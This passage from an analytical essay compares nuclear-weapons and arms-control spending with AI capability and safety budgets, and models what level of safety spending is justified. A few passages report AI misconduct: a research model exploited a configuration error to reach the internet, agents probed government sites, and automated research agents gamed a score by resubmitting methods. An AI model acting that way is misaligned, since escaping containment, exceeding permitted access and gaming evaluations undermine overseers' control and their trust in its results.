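Third, the ratio may understate later danger, because once someone has shown how to build a system, building a similar one quickly gets cheaper. Researchers at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computing power needed for a language model to reach a given level of performance had halved about every eight months, with a plausible range of 5 to 14 months. Even if chips got no cheaper, a training run that costs $225 million today would cost about $1.2 million in five years if the computing power needed halved every eight months, or about $12 million if it halved every 14 months. The estimate measures performance by how well models predict text, and dangerous abilities may not get cheaper at the same rate.

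A frontier model that only a few companies can afford now could be affordable for thousands of organizations in a few years. Their spending would hardly show up in a total for frontier AI spending. Nuclear weapons have not become cheaper in this way, partly because plutonium and enriched uranium are still hard to make.

AI capabilities also last without further spending. A state that stopped paying to maintain its nuclear arsenal would eventually lose it, because warheads age and submarines wear out. But a company that publishes a model's weights can't take them back, and anyone with enough computers can keep running the model for years. A year of low AI investment would therefore reduce the ratio without removing any existing dangerous capability.

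### Who pays and who benefits

States pay for nuclear weapons with taxes and get no income from them. According to ICAN, the cost per resident in 2025 was $199 in the United States, $181 in Britain and $10 in China. If deterrence works, the spending provides security to taxpayers and to allies who pay little or nothing. Otherwise, taxpayers get almost nothing except jobs and some research, which other spending could also have provided.

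In the third quarter of 2026, customer payments covered about 70% of what OpenAI and Anthropic spent, up from 38% in 2025. Investors paid most of the rest. Customers presumably value the products at least as much as they pay for them, so cutting a dollar of capability investment would deprive them of something useful in a way that cutting a dollar from the arsenal wouldn't. But their payments don't account for harm to other people. A company that uses a model to write software has no reason to pay more because the same model could help someone attack a power grid.

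Commercial success also raises the AI ratio for reasons that have little to do with danger. If the number of customers doubles, a developer needs roughly twice as much computing power to serve them, even if the model stays the same. Wider use may increase the risk of misuse, but there is no reason to expect the risk to double. If customers or investors lost interest, spending and the ratio would both fall, even if AI were no safer.

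A legislature can cut arsenal spending by voting for a smaller budget, as Congress did when it took half a billion dollars out of the request for the Sentinel missile. Legislatures don't set the budget for most AI spending, but they can try to limit it by taxing developers, requiring licenses, making companies liable for damage or restricting the supply of chips and electricity. These measures are slower and less direct, and companies may be able to avoid some of them by moving abroad.

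Arsenals are also hard to cut in practice. Companies with a significant role in US nuclear weapons spent about $134 million on lobbying in Washington in 2025, according to ICAN, though that includes lobbying on their other products. The Pentagon kept Sentinel despite its cost overrun, and ICAN expects the missile to stay in service past 2100 if it lasts as long as the one it replaces. AI chips, by contrast, wear out or become obsolete within several years, and a developer that loses its customers can't keep buying new ones. Capability investment could therefore fall much faster than arsenal spending, though market conditions would probably cause the drop before legislation did.

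## Checking what money for risk reduction can buy

Doubling spending on risk reduction doesn't necessarily double the protection, although a spending ratio can make it appear to. Some of the largest reductions in nuclear danger cost governments very little, because states agreed to destroy weapons or not to build them. In other cases, the reductions came mainly from funding, and the results depended on how well officials spent it. AI safety has examples of both.

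### The INF Treaty

In December 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which banned land-based missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometers. By mid-1991 they had destroyed 2,692 missiles, more than two-thirds of them Soviet. These included 654 SS-20s, the last of which the Soviet Union eliminated in May 1991, according to Harahan's *On-Site Inspections Under the INF Treaty*. Each SS-20 carried three warheads, for a total of nearly 2,000.

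The treaty let each side send inspectors to the other's bases and keep a permanent post outside one of the other's missile factories. The Congressional Budget Office's *U.S. Costs of Verification and Compliance Under Pending Arms Treaties* (1990) estimated what this would cost the United States.

| One-time US costs | Millions of 1990 dollars |
|---|---|
| Hosting the Soviet post at a factory in Magna, Utah | 105–110 |
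| Setting up the US post at a factory in Votkinsk, Russia | 45–50 |
| Destroying US missiles under Soviet inspection | 55–135 |
| Watching the Soviet Union destroy its missiles | 15–30 |
| Checking declared bases at the start and when they closed | 25–80 |
| Research and development | 50–100 |
| Planning and management | 5–15 |
| **Total** | **300–520** |

Recurring costs added $35 million to $75 million a year, mostly for the two factory posts. Over the 13 years of inspections, the total was $775 million to $1.55 billion, or about $290,000 to $580,000 for each missile that either side destroyed.

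The US government reportedly spent about $100 million protecting communications around Magna, so that Soviet inspectors couldn't pick up secrets unrelated to the treaty. No other item was certain to cost as much, and this spending did nothing to check Soviet compliance. The Soviet Union spent less on its own inspections. It used no X-ray machine like the $40 million one at Votkinsk, and it flew many of its inspectors on its commercial airline.

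Destroying the missiles also saved money. GAO's *INF Treaty* (1988), a study by Congress's audit agency, put the program costs of the two newest American missile types at $6.05 billion through fiscal 1987. The Army expected to save $1.2 billion on one of them by 1995, and the Air Force had found more than $550 million of equipment from the other to reuse. Together, those amounts exceed the high estimate of the treaty's cost, so the United States probably saved more than it spent.

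A risk reduction budget would have shown only part of what the inspections cost. The Congressional Budget Office counted their full economic cost, including the use of military aircraft and staff that the government already had. For example, an Air Force crew might fly inspectors to Russia instead of making a training flight, and the cost would stay in the Air Force budget. When the inspections ended after 13 years, risk reduction spending fell, but the missiles remained destroyed. The ratio of weapons spending to risk reduction spending would have risen slightly even though nothing had become more dangerous.

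It is harder to tell how much of the result to credit to the treaty, because relations between the two countries were improving quickly and the Soviet Union might have retired some of the missiles anyway. The Congressional Budget Office left out the cost of retiring weapons that the United States would clearly have given up even without a treaty. Benefits should be counted the same way, but nobody can say how many SS-20s would have survived the collapse of the Soviet Union without the treaty.

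Inspection also can't make a state comply. According to the same 1990 study, the United States had detected several suspected Soviet violations of earlier agreements, and the hard part was usually getting Moscow to change its behavior. The same problem arose with the INF Treaty. The United States raised concerns about Russian violations from at least 2013 and withdrew in 2019, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Treaty Between the United States of America and the Union of Soviet Socialist Republics*. More money for verification would not have helped much with a violation Washington already believed it had found.

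In 1990, larger treaties also looked like a bargain. The Congressional Budget Office studied five further accords, including START, which limited long-range nuclear weapons, and a treaty on conventional forces in Europe. It expected all five to cost the United States at most $3 billion at the start and $0.7 billion a year afterwards, and to save about $9.2 billion a year. Most of the savings would come from START and the conventional forces treaty, so not all of them would come from nuclear arms control. START was also expected to reduce warheads by only 10% to 30%, rather than the 50% its limits seemed to require, because its rules counted many bombers as carrying fewer weapons than they could.

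### New START

New START, which replaced START, had a simpler inspection system that provided more information. START assigned a number of warheads to each type of launcher, while New START limited deployed warheads directly and let inspectors check them. The Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance* describes the newer system as cheaper and easier to operate.

Before the pandemic there were eighteen inspection visits a year, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Nukes Without Limits*. In 1990 a short-notice inspection of a Soviet base cost the United States between $22,000 and $115,000 for staff and travel. Prices have risen roughly two and a half times since then, so eighteen such visits would now cost between $1 million and $5 million a year. Training, headquarters staff and satellites would add to the cost, but satellites also serve other intelligence purposes.

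Both countries suspended the visits in 2020, and in 2023 Russia stopped taking part in inspections and data exchanges. Yet New START's limits appear to have roughly held. The Arms Control Association's *New START on the Brink* reports that the US State Department thought Russia might have exceeded the warhead limit by a small number during parts of 2024, but had high confidence that there was no large-scale activity above the limits. Something other than fear of inspectors kept Russia close to the limits, perhaps the expectation that the United States would exceed them too if Russia did.

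The inspections still have value. Without them, each side has to rely more on satellites and intelligence, which can't show how many warheads are inside a missile. That uncertainty can lead a government to plan for the worst and build more weapons than it needs.

New START expired on February 5, 2026. Russia had offered to keep to the treaty's main limits for another year without verification, and President Trump had said this sounded like a good idea, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath*. On the day the treaty expired, he called for a new and better one instead. The Arms Control Association's *The End of New START and What's Next?* (2026) found that month that there were no legally binding limits on the US and Russian arsenals and no active negotiations.

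The Congressional Budget Office (2020) had already examined what the end of the treaty could cost the Pentagon. Its answer depended almost entirely on what the United States did next. As The Washington Times (2020) reported, the one-time costs were:

- nothing, if the United States kept its existing plans
- $100 million to $172 billion, if it expanded to 3,000–3,500 warheads
- $88 billion to $439 billion, if it expanded to 6,000.

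The ranges are so wide because putting more warheads on existing missiles is cheap, while building more missiles, submarines and bombers is very expensive. The United States could therefore roughly double its deployed warheads for about $100 million, less than 0.2% of what it spends on its arsenal in a year. A treaty that prevents this may greatly reduce danger even though it saves almost no money.

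### Programs that paid for results

The collapse of the Soviet Union left thousands of weapons in countries that could hardly afford to guard them. Congress responded in 1991 by creating the program now called Cooperative Threat Reduction, which Senators Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar had proposed. The Pentagon spent roughly $8 billion on it over two decades. By about 2013, Lugar's office had counted more than 7,600 deactivated warheads, about 900 destroyed intercontinental missiles and about 500 destroyed silos. Ukraine, Kazakhstan and Belarus gave up all the nuclear weapons they had inherited.

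Dividing the whole budget by the number of warheads gives about $1 million per warhead. This overstates the cost per warhead, because the budget also covered work on chemical and biological weapons. By comparison, the United States now spends $13.7 million a year for each warhead it owns.

The money probably did not cause all of these results. START already required many of the eliminations, and a "deactivated" warhead had been removed from its missile but not necessarily dismantled. Some members of Congress also complained that American aid freed Russian money for new weapons. The case for the program is strongest where the owner of the weapons lacked money or wanted help as part of a deal, as Ukraine did.

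Some of the money achieved nothing. In 2002 the Pentagon's inspector general found that the program had spent about $95 million on a plant to dispose of Russian rocket fuel before learning that Russia had used the fuel to launch spacecraft. The program spent a similar amount on preparations for a plant to destroy rocket motors, but the plant was never built. These two failures cost less than 3% of the total, so they are a weak argument against the program. But a spending ratio would count each dollar spent on the unused fuel plant as protection, the same as a dollar spent destroying missiles.

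The American purchase of Russian bomb-grade uranium is an example of the opposite error. Under a 1993 agreement, Russia diluted 500 tonnes of it, enough for about 20,000 warheads, and sold it as fuel for American nuclear power plants. Deliveries continued until 2013, and the fuel at times generated about a tenth of US electricity. The two governments valued the deal at around $12 billion when they signed it, but power companies paid most of the cost because they needed fuel anyway.

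The deal did need some taxpayer money. A dispute over part of the uranium threatened it, and in 1999 Congress provided $325 million to settle the dispute. That is about $16 million a year over 20 years, so one of the largest eliminations of bomb material ever would barely appear in a count of risk reduction spending.

In 1998, the US government privatized the company that bought the fuel, which left the agreement dependent on a buyer whose interests differed from the government's. The economist Joseph Stiglitz, who had advised President Clinton, argued that a private company had little reason to import Russian uranium that competed with its own production. The agreement survived, but it covered only material that Russia had declared surplus, and Russia kept hundreds of tonnes more.

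### Restraint in a safety budget

Most AI safety work resembles Cooperative Threat Reduction more than a treaty, because more money can buy more of what it needs: researchers, computing power for tests, and security staff and equipment to protect models from theft. But a developer can also reduce risk without more spending, by waiting.

OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from September 20 to October 1, 2026, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk*. A research model had used a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet, The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports. When work resumed, OpenAI had tightened its security and barred internet access during frontier training, according to KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*.

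OpenAI's computing for research could cost $28 billion in 2026, or about $77 million a day. If the pause had left all of it idle for 11 days, the company would have wasted about $840 million, more than half of the low estimate for all AI safety spending on the middle count. The true cost was surely lower, since the pause covered only the most capable models and OpenAI could use the chips for other work. An accountant would record any idle chips as ordinary computing costs, so the cost of the pause would count as capability investment rather than safety spending.

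The pause was OpenAI's second in three months, according to KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*. In August the company had stopped reinforcement learning, in which a model practices tasks and learns from a score, for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. OpenAI said in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* that it was strengthening its research environments and extending its monitoring, and that its largest planned reinforcement learning run remained on hold.

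Some of the August measures do cost money. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* gives the cost as a share of computing, so the dollar amount depends on how much computing the monitoring covers. Twenty percent of all OpenAI's research computing would be $5.6 billion, more than the high estimate for the whole field on the middle count, while 20% of a few large training runs would be a small fraction of that. Either way, the 6% share assumed for OpenAI in the high estimate might be too low for late 2026.

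Anthropic argued in the same month that its safeguards were good enough to continue without a pause, and pointed to a 186-page risk report. A safety budget can't show which company made the better decision. A developer may pause because it is careful, or because its controls failed and it had no choice. OpenAI's September pause was probably some of both, because it followed a containment failure and the company stopped work to fix it.

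### How much money AI safety can use

The supply of experienced people limits how fast the field can grow. If a mid-level safety researcher costs $600,000 a year, an extra $1 billion would pay for about 1,700 of them for a year. *Safety Spending at Scale* estimates that the world has only 2,000 to 3,500 dedicated safety researchers, so the field would have to grow by half or more in a year. New researchers also need experienced people to train them, so some of the money would go into higher salaries for researchers already in the field.

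Computing power is easier to buy. The same $1 billion is less than 4% of what OpenAI may spend on research computing this year. Whether the extra computing power would make AI safer depends on having good experiments to run, and AI agents may soon be able to design and run many of them.

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) tested this on ten problems, such as deception, flattery and giving in to requests designed to get around a model's safeguards. For each problem, five agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. They read earlier research, proposed a training method, tried it on a small open model for about 30 minutes on one chip, and shared the results. Each method's overall score was the geometric mean of its scores on three to five tests, so a method that failed to improve on one test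 scored zero overall, even if it improved on the others.

The agents' best methods reduced all ten problems. They also worked on a test the agents had never seen and on models up to 4.7 times larger. On the seven problems for which 28 experienced researchers had proposed solutions, the agents' best method beat the best human idea after an average of 6.4 hours.

The comparison favors the agents, because the researchers had up to eight hours to develop an idea and couldn't revise it after seeing a result, while the agents' winner was the best of roughly 150 attempts. But the difference in cost is large enough to matter, at about $4 an hour for an agent and $150 for a researcher. Five agents working for 48 hours would cost $960 in fees, so agents could attempt all ten problems for about $10,000. The chips, and building the system and its tests, would cost extra.

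Starting the agents from a human idea didn't improve their results, so for problems like these, experienced researchers may do more good by building the tests that agents work on. Chen and colleagues describe researchers' time as the bottleneck in fixing such problems, and cheap agents could relieve it.

The agents may be much less useful for the problems that matter most. They need a measurable score to work towards, and nobody has a good test for a failure that hasn't appeared yet. Some failures may emerge only when a model works on its own for days, so experiments on them would take far longer than 30 minutes. Chen and colleagues warn that safety might then improve more slowly than capability, where feedback is easier to get. The agents also cheated in 2.4% of their 1,601 attempts, mostly by resubmitting the same method to get a higher score by chance.

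Some evidence comes from a larger model, an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. An agent built on Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours improving it and brought its score on a safety audit to 65%. The released version, which had gone through all of Anthropic's safety training, scored 72%. If that result holds for other measures of safety, much of the safety training developers now pay for could become cheap, and safety spending could fall while models became safer.

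Cheap research could also do harm. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* that automated research could produce convincing results with systematic errors that neither people nor agents notice, even if the agents were trying to help. A developer with false confidence in such results would release a model that it could have held back had it known it had no solution. Money spent on this research would count as safety spending even though it made an accident more likely.

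### Choosing what to fund

Funders have a related problem, because even experts find it hard to tell which safety research is worth doing. In *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026), experienced researchers scored proposals written by an AI model, discussed their disagreements in pairs and then revised their scores. Before the discussion, they agreed on which of two proposals was better only 53% of the time. Afterward, they agreed 68% of the time, counting only judgments they held with strong confidence.

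Baig and colleagues then kept 92 pairs in which the two proposals' scores differed by at least two points out of five. They estimated that another researcher would pick the same proposal in these easier pairs 77% of the time. The best AI model tested by August 2026 did so 60% of the time overall and 69% of the time when the two proposals addressed different questions. Most models did little better than guessing.

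One reader in the LessWrong discussion of *TASTE* fairly objected that the researchers seemed to have only about ten minutes for each proposal. A funder who studies an application for days may judge it better. Agreement is also an imperfect measure, since experts can agree and be wrong. But if even half of the disagreement remained after careful study, funders, and AI agents choosing their own projects, would have trouble finding the best ones.

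The usual argument from neglect assumes that funders pay for the best projects first. The argument is weaker if funders can't rank projects reliably, because the next project may then be about as good as the last one they funded. More money would keep buying useful work for longer, although the average project would be worse than if funders could identify the best ones.

These studies suggest that AI safety can use more money, but some areas can use it better than others. More computing power and AI agents can probably speed up work on problems that already have good tests. Where good tests don't exist, the money has to pay for training people and developing better tests, which takes years.

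### What it might cost to verify an AI agreement

States could also agree to limit AI development, as they did with missiles. There doesn't seem to be a published estimate of the cost of verifying such an agreement. The INF Treaty's monitoring posts at missile factories give a rough idea of what permanent monitoring costs. Setting up the American post at Votkinsk and hosting the Soviet one at Magna cost the United States about $155 million in 1990 dollars, and running them cost $30 million to $50 million a year.

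If inspecting one data center costs as much as it did at Votkinsk, and hosting the inspectors costs as much as it did at Magna, monitoring 100 data centers would cost about $40 billion to set up and $7.5 billion to $12.5 billion a year at today's prices. The yearly amount is more than the middle count's high estimate of all AI safety spending, but less than 2% of the $740 billion that four technology companies plan to invest in 2026.

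The real cost could be very different. Inspectors at Votkinsk only had to check large objects leaving through a gate. AI chips look the same from outside whether they are training a dangerous model or answering customers' questions, so inspectors would need some way to check what the chips were doing. Software or devices attached to the chips might do this for much less than a permanent team, but they would first have to be shown to work even when a developer tried to fool them. Companies would also want to protect their research and their customers' data, and at Magna protecting secrets cost more than anything else.

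## Deciding how much safety spending is enough

Whether a safety budget should grow depends on its marginal value, which is how much good the next dollar would do. A spending ratio doesn't measure that, so a ratio of 38 to 1, or even 77 to 1, doesn't show that anyone spends too little on safety. An office building costs far more than its smoke alarms, but a second set of alarms could still be a waste of money.

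The average value of spending is easier to calculate than the value of another dollar, but it can mislead. Cooperative Threat Reduction spent an average of about $1 million per deactivated warhead, which seems cheap, but further spending could not remove any more warheads from Ukraine, Kazakhstan and Belarus once they had none left.

### A small model

Suppose that an AI disaster would cost L and has probability p if nobody spends anything on safety. Safety spending of s lowers the probability to p·e^(−s/k), where k describes how expensive safety is. Each additional k dollars removes 63% of whatever risk remains, and halving the risk takes about 0.7k. Society's total cost is the spending plus the expected loss:

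s + L·p·e^(−s/k)

The next dollar avoids (Lp/k)·e^(−s/k) dollars of expected loss. It is worth spending as long as that amount is more than one dollar, so the best budget is the point where it equals one:

s* = k·ln(Lp/k)

If Lp is smaller than k, even the first dollar avoids less than a dollar of loss, and the best budget is zero.

For illustration, let L be $100 trillion (roughly a year of world output), p be 1% and k be $10 billion. The first dollar then avoids $100 of expected loss, and the best budget is about $46 billion. At that budget, spending avoids more than $21 of expected loss per dollar on average, but the last dollar avoids only $1. Anyone who judged the budget by its average would keep spending far beyond $46 billion, even though each extra dollar would avoid less than $1 of expected loss.

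The formula doesn't include capability investment, so it matters only if it changes one of the inputs. The table starts from the $118 billion that OpenAI and Anthropic may spend in 2026 and assumes that p grows in proportion to spending.

| Capability investment | Risk without safety spending | Best safety budget | Best ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| $118 billion | 1% | $46 billion | 2.6 |
| $236 billion | 2% | $53 billion | 4.5 |
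| $472 billion | 4% | $60 billion | 7.9 |
| $1,180 billion | 10% | $69 billion | 17 |

As investment grows, the best safety budget becomes a smaller share of it. This is because an extra $7 billion of safety spending halves the risk, however large the risk is, which is enough to cancel a doubling of the risk. For the best safety budget to double along with investment, p would have to rise from 1% to 100%.

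This result depends on the shape of the curve. If the risk instead fell to p/(1 + s/k), so that each further reduction cost more than the last, the best budget would be $90 billion, or $131 billion if p doubled. The best ratio would still rise, but more slowly.

A more serious objection is that k may not stay fixed. Stronger models could be harder to make safe. If doubling capability investment doubled both p and k, the best safety budget would also double, from $46 billion to $92 billion, and the best ratio of safety to capability spending wouldn't change. This is probably the strongest argument for tying safety budgets to capability budgets. But stronger models could also make safety research cheaper. If p doubled while k halved, the best budget would fall to $30 billion.

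The best budget depends more on k than on any other input, and nobody has measured k. With the other inputs unchanged, the best budget is $7 billion if k is $1 billion, $230 billion if k is $100 billion, and zero if k is above $1 trillion.

The period that the 1% risk covers matters almost as much. If the 1% is a yearly risk that needs new spending each year, $46 billion a year is 9 to 30 times the middle count of AI safety spending. If it is the total risk over a decade, and safety research keeps its value, the $46 billion can be spread over ten years, or $4.6 billion a year, which is within the range of what the world may already be spending.

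Better estimates of L and p would help. In *We Don’t Need to Wait for an AI Disaster*, Carpenter (2026) points out that the US government has for years required insurers to price hypothetical terrorist attacks, and proposes the same exercise for the most severe AI risks. Insurers could probably estimate the damage more easily than the probability, since there has been no such disaster to learn from.

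### Slower development and other omissions

A developer can lower the risk by slowing down as well as by spending more on safety. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* compares the two using a model of a laboratory that gives 50% of its computing power to capability research, 45% to customers and 5% to safety. Any extra computing power for safety must come from one of the other two uses. Taking it from capability research delays each new level of capability, which gives safety researchers more time to prepare but also keeps the laboratory at each dangerous level for longer.

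In the main scenario, the chance of catastrophe is 75% if the laboratory keeps those shares. Moving computing from customers to safety early cuts this to 51%, but customers lose about a ninth of the services they would otherwise have received before development finished. The best policy tested that also slows capability research lowers the chance by less than one further percentage point.

That near-tie depends on customers being able to immediately use the computing power freed when capability research ends. If they couldn't, they would lose little from delay, and slowing research would be the cheaper way to pay for safety. Slowing research is also cheaper if research takes more than about 64% of computing. In one developer's 2026 accounts, at least 73% of computing costs were for something other than serving paying customers, although some of that presumably went to safety and internal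 use. The 75% is a judgment about one scenario, so the comparison between policies is more useful than the probabilities.

Slowing AI development also sacrifices less if the economy can grow without advanced AI. "The AI Dilemma", an online extension of an earlier model by Charles Jones, adds this possibility and finds that it weakens the case for accepting a high risk.

Competition still discourages AI developers from slowing down alone, and a RAND study of the race to build human-level AI concluded that this will continue until the competitors can coordinate. Even so, the leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies made new commitments in September 2026 as part of a proposed slowdown. The Atlantic Council's *What the proposed AI slowdown means for the US, China, and humanity* (2026) assesses the proposal.

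The small model also leaves out spending that reduces the damage from a disaster rather than its likelihood, although cutting the damage L by a tenth is worth as much in the model as cutting the likelihood p by a tenth. Brian Jackson of RAND argues that damaging AI incidents may become fairly regular, and recommends preparations such as limits on how fast AI agents can act and backup systems that don't depend on AI. A count of AI safety spending that covers only developers and researchers would miss most of this work.

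Finally, the model treats society as a single spender, but a company can't lose more than it is worth. For a developer worth $2 trillion, L is $2 trillion instead of $100 trillion, and the best budget for its shareholders is $7 billion instead of $46 billion. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) argues that companies probably also do too little exploratory safety research, because it has high upfront costs and its benefits spread to competitors. Adjustments to a company's own products are less of a concern, because the company keeps most of the benefit. These incentives are a better reason to expect underspending than any spending ratio, since they would hold even if safety budgets were large.

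### Jones's estimate

The most detailed attempt to set a level is Jones's *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, a March 2025 draft. It uses the same exponential curve as the model above, except that some of the risk remains however much anyone spends. The main assumptions are:

- a 1% risk of extinction, arriving once, after ten years
- half of that risk can be eliminated
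- spending a full year's GDP would eliminate half of the part that can be
- a life is worth $10 million, or about 180 years of average consumption
- future generations count for nothing.

With these assumptions, the best level of spending is 15.8% of GDP a year for a decade, which lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%. Halving the initial risk lowers the best level of spending to 8.3%. Giving some weight to one future generation raises it to 29.5%.

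Jones is uncertain about the inputs, so he also ran 10 million simulations with values drawn from wide ranges. The initial risk, for example, ranged from 0% to 2%. The best level of spending averaged 8.1% of GDP, and at least 1% was justified in 65% of the runs. In 33% of them, the best level was zero, mainly because the risk was very low or money did little to reduce it. Jones compares these results with the Covid-19 pandemic, when Americans gave up about 4% of GDP in response to a mortality risk of roughly 0.3%, though he notes that this response was not necessarily the right size.

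The baseline result fails a simple check, because the program would cost about four times as much as it is worth. Using Jones's figure of $85,000 for GDP per person, spending 15.8% of GDP a year for ten years comes to about $134,000 per person. Lowering the risk of death by 0.33 percentage points is worth $33,000 per person if a life is worth $10 million.

The cause appears to be that the equation for the best level of spending compares the value of remaining life with the consumption people give up in one year, although the spending lasts ten years. The draft's opening calculation avoids this mismatch by dividing the value of removing the risk by the number of years. If the equation counts all ten years of cost, the best level of spending is zero in the baseline case and would be zero in most of the simulations. Giving some weight to one future generation raises the baseline figure to about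 5% of GDP a year.

So Jones's conclusion can still be right, but the selfish baseline alone doesn't support it. A larger risk or more effective spending would also help support it. The later book chapter, *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025), repeats in its abstract that spending at least 1% of GDP a year is justified in most scenarios, without counting future generations.

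The assumption about effectiveness matters even more than the arithmetic. Jones assumes that spending a year of US GDP (about $29 trillion) would remove half of the avoidable risk, which makes k about $42 trillion, more than 4,000 times the $10 billion used above. Neither value is based on evidence. Safety research that costs billions would hardly change the avoidable risk if Jones's value is right, but would nearly eliminate it if k is $10 billion.

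Shulman and Thornley similarly argue that ordinary cost-benefit analysis justifies much more government spending on preventing nuclear war, pandemics and AI disasters, even without the longtermist premise that people in the distant future matter enormously. They prefer this argument because the longtermist one would also justify extreme sacrifices that voters wouldn't accept.

### RAND's break-even test

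RAND's *Reality Checking a Major National R&D Investment in AI Trustworthiness, Safety, and Security* (March 2026) examines whether a $10 billion national research program could be justified under a range of plausible assumptions about AI's risks, benefits and costs. It uses break-even analysis, according to a summary in Society Speaks' *Feitscontrole van een groot nationaal onderzoeks- en ontwikkelingsinvestering in betrouwbaarheid* (2026), a Dutch version of a public discussion page. A related RAND report from October 2025 uses similar reasoning to explore what must be true for prevention, mitigation and response measures to be worth their cost.

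A break-even analysis doesn't require an estimate of k. The analyst calculates how much a program would have to reduce the risk to pay for itself, and readers can then judge whether a reduction that large is likely. For a $10 billion program whose only benefit is a lower chance of one disaster, the required reduction in probability is $10 billion divided by the cost of the disaster.

| Cost of the disaster | Reduction in probability needed to break even |
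|---|---|
| $100 billion | 10 percentage points |
| $1 trillion | 1 percentage point |
| $100 trillion | 0.01 percentage points |

Any other benefit reduces the losses the program must prevent to justify its cost. For instance, if more trustworthy AI were worth $4 billion to the businesses that use it, the program would need to prevent only $6 billion of expected losses.

The method is useful for deciding whether to fund a program, but much less useful for choosing its budget. In the small model above, any program costing up to about $1 trillion is at least as good as spending nothing, although the best budget is $46 billion. The last $950 billion would accomplish almost nothing, but the program as a whole still passes the test because the gains from the early spending are so large. An analyst can avoid this problem by testing each addition separately, for example by asking what a second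 $10 billion would have to achieve.

A break-even test also doesn't compare a program with other uses of the money. One participant in the Society Speaks discussion objected that the spending might take resources from health care and education. The objection is fair because a program that returns $2 per dollar is a poor choice if another would return $5.

A $10 billion program would be a big change for the US government. CSIS's *Innovation Lightbulb* puts federal spending on non-defense AI research, for all purposes, at about $3.3 billion in fiscal 2025, so the program would equal about three years of spending at that rate. Much of its value would therefore depend on how quickly researchers could use the money well.

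### One-third of research budgets

In 2024 the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and colleagues called for at least a third of AI research and development budgets to go to safety and ethical use. Other AI research and development would then receive at most twice as much as safety and ethical use.

Unlike Jones's estimate, the proposal doesn't require anyone to agree on the chance of extinction. The amount also grows with research budgets, which helps if stronger models are harder to make safe. And if every developer has to follow the same rule, none of them falls behind a less careful rival.

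The weakness of the one-third share is that it isn't based on what an extra dollar of spending would achieve. OpenAI and Anthropic may spend $36 billion to $44 billion on research computing in 2026, and a third of that would be $12 billion to $15 billion. In the small model, this is too little. But if their research budgets grew past about $140 billion and the risk stayed at 1%, a third would be too much. "Ethical use" is also broader than preventing serious harm, so a company could reach a third partly through work that does little to reduce the worst risks.

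Developers seem to be far below the target. Anthropic estimated that safety took 6% of its research computing in one week of July 2026, less than a fifth of the proposed share, and OpenAI did not fulfill its earlier promise of 20% for one safety team. Computing is only part of a research budget, so neither figure is an exact test, and a share that includes salaries could be somewhat higher.

Public funders may be closer. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Trust Issues*, about 6% of the National Science Foundation's AI funding went to robustness each year, and about 2% each to interpretability and fairness. The share for privacy-preserving methods rose from 0.1% to about 5%. Together the four areas make up about 15%, although fairness and privacy research mostly addresses harms other than catastrophe.

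The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has since proposed minimum shares of computing power for safety research and for customers, along with a monthly limit on risk. The limit could keep a developer that meets its safety quota from acting recklessly anyway. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) called for faster growth in public and private funding for safety research.

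### When a ratio is still useful

A high ratio can be a sign of neglect, which is a reason to look for good projects. Whether to fund them depends on what they would achieve, since a problem can be neglected even if money would do little to solve it.

Comparisons with an ideal budget need the same caution. *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs* (Impatient_Longtermist, 2025) cites Jones's work and claims that spending should be more than a thousand times higher. Jones's figure of 1% of US GDP is about $290 billion, which is 56 to 190 times the middle count of AI safety spending for 2026. Even that smaller gap depends on accepting Jones's figure.

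A share or ratio also works as a target if outsiders can check it. The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence recommended in 2021 that non-defense federal spending on AI research reach $16 billion by fiscal 2025. Because the commission gave an amount and a date, CSIS could show that the government had reached only about a fifth of that amount. OpenAI's 20% promise also included a number, but no one outside the company could measure the result.

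Checking what share of its computing power a company uses for safety research is partly feasible. According to *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, cloud providers can see whether a customer is training a model or running one, but have more trouble telling safety research from capability research. A company under pressure to meet a target would be tempted to relabel ordinary research as safety. Independent evaluators inside the company could catch some of this if they used a definition of safety research that the company hadn't written.

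An advantage of setting the target as a share of research spending, rather than in dollars, is that a developer can meet it by slowing down. A company that spends $6 of every $100 of its research budget on safety could raise that share to a third by cutting total research spending to $18 and keeping safety spending at $6. Whether this would be better than raising safety spending to $47 and leaving other research unchanged depends on how delay and safety research each affect the risk.

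Ratios are most reliable for following one field over time. If a count misses half of all safety spending every year, the ratio is twice as high as it should be, but its trend is still right. The rise in the US warhead ratio, measured with the same two accounts each year, is therefore more informative than the difference between the nuclear and AI ratios. But a rising ratio doesn't always mean that safety spending is too low. In the small model, the best ratio rises from 2.6 to 4.5 when investment doubles.
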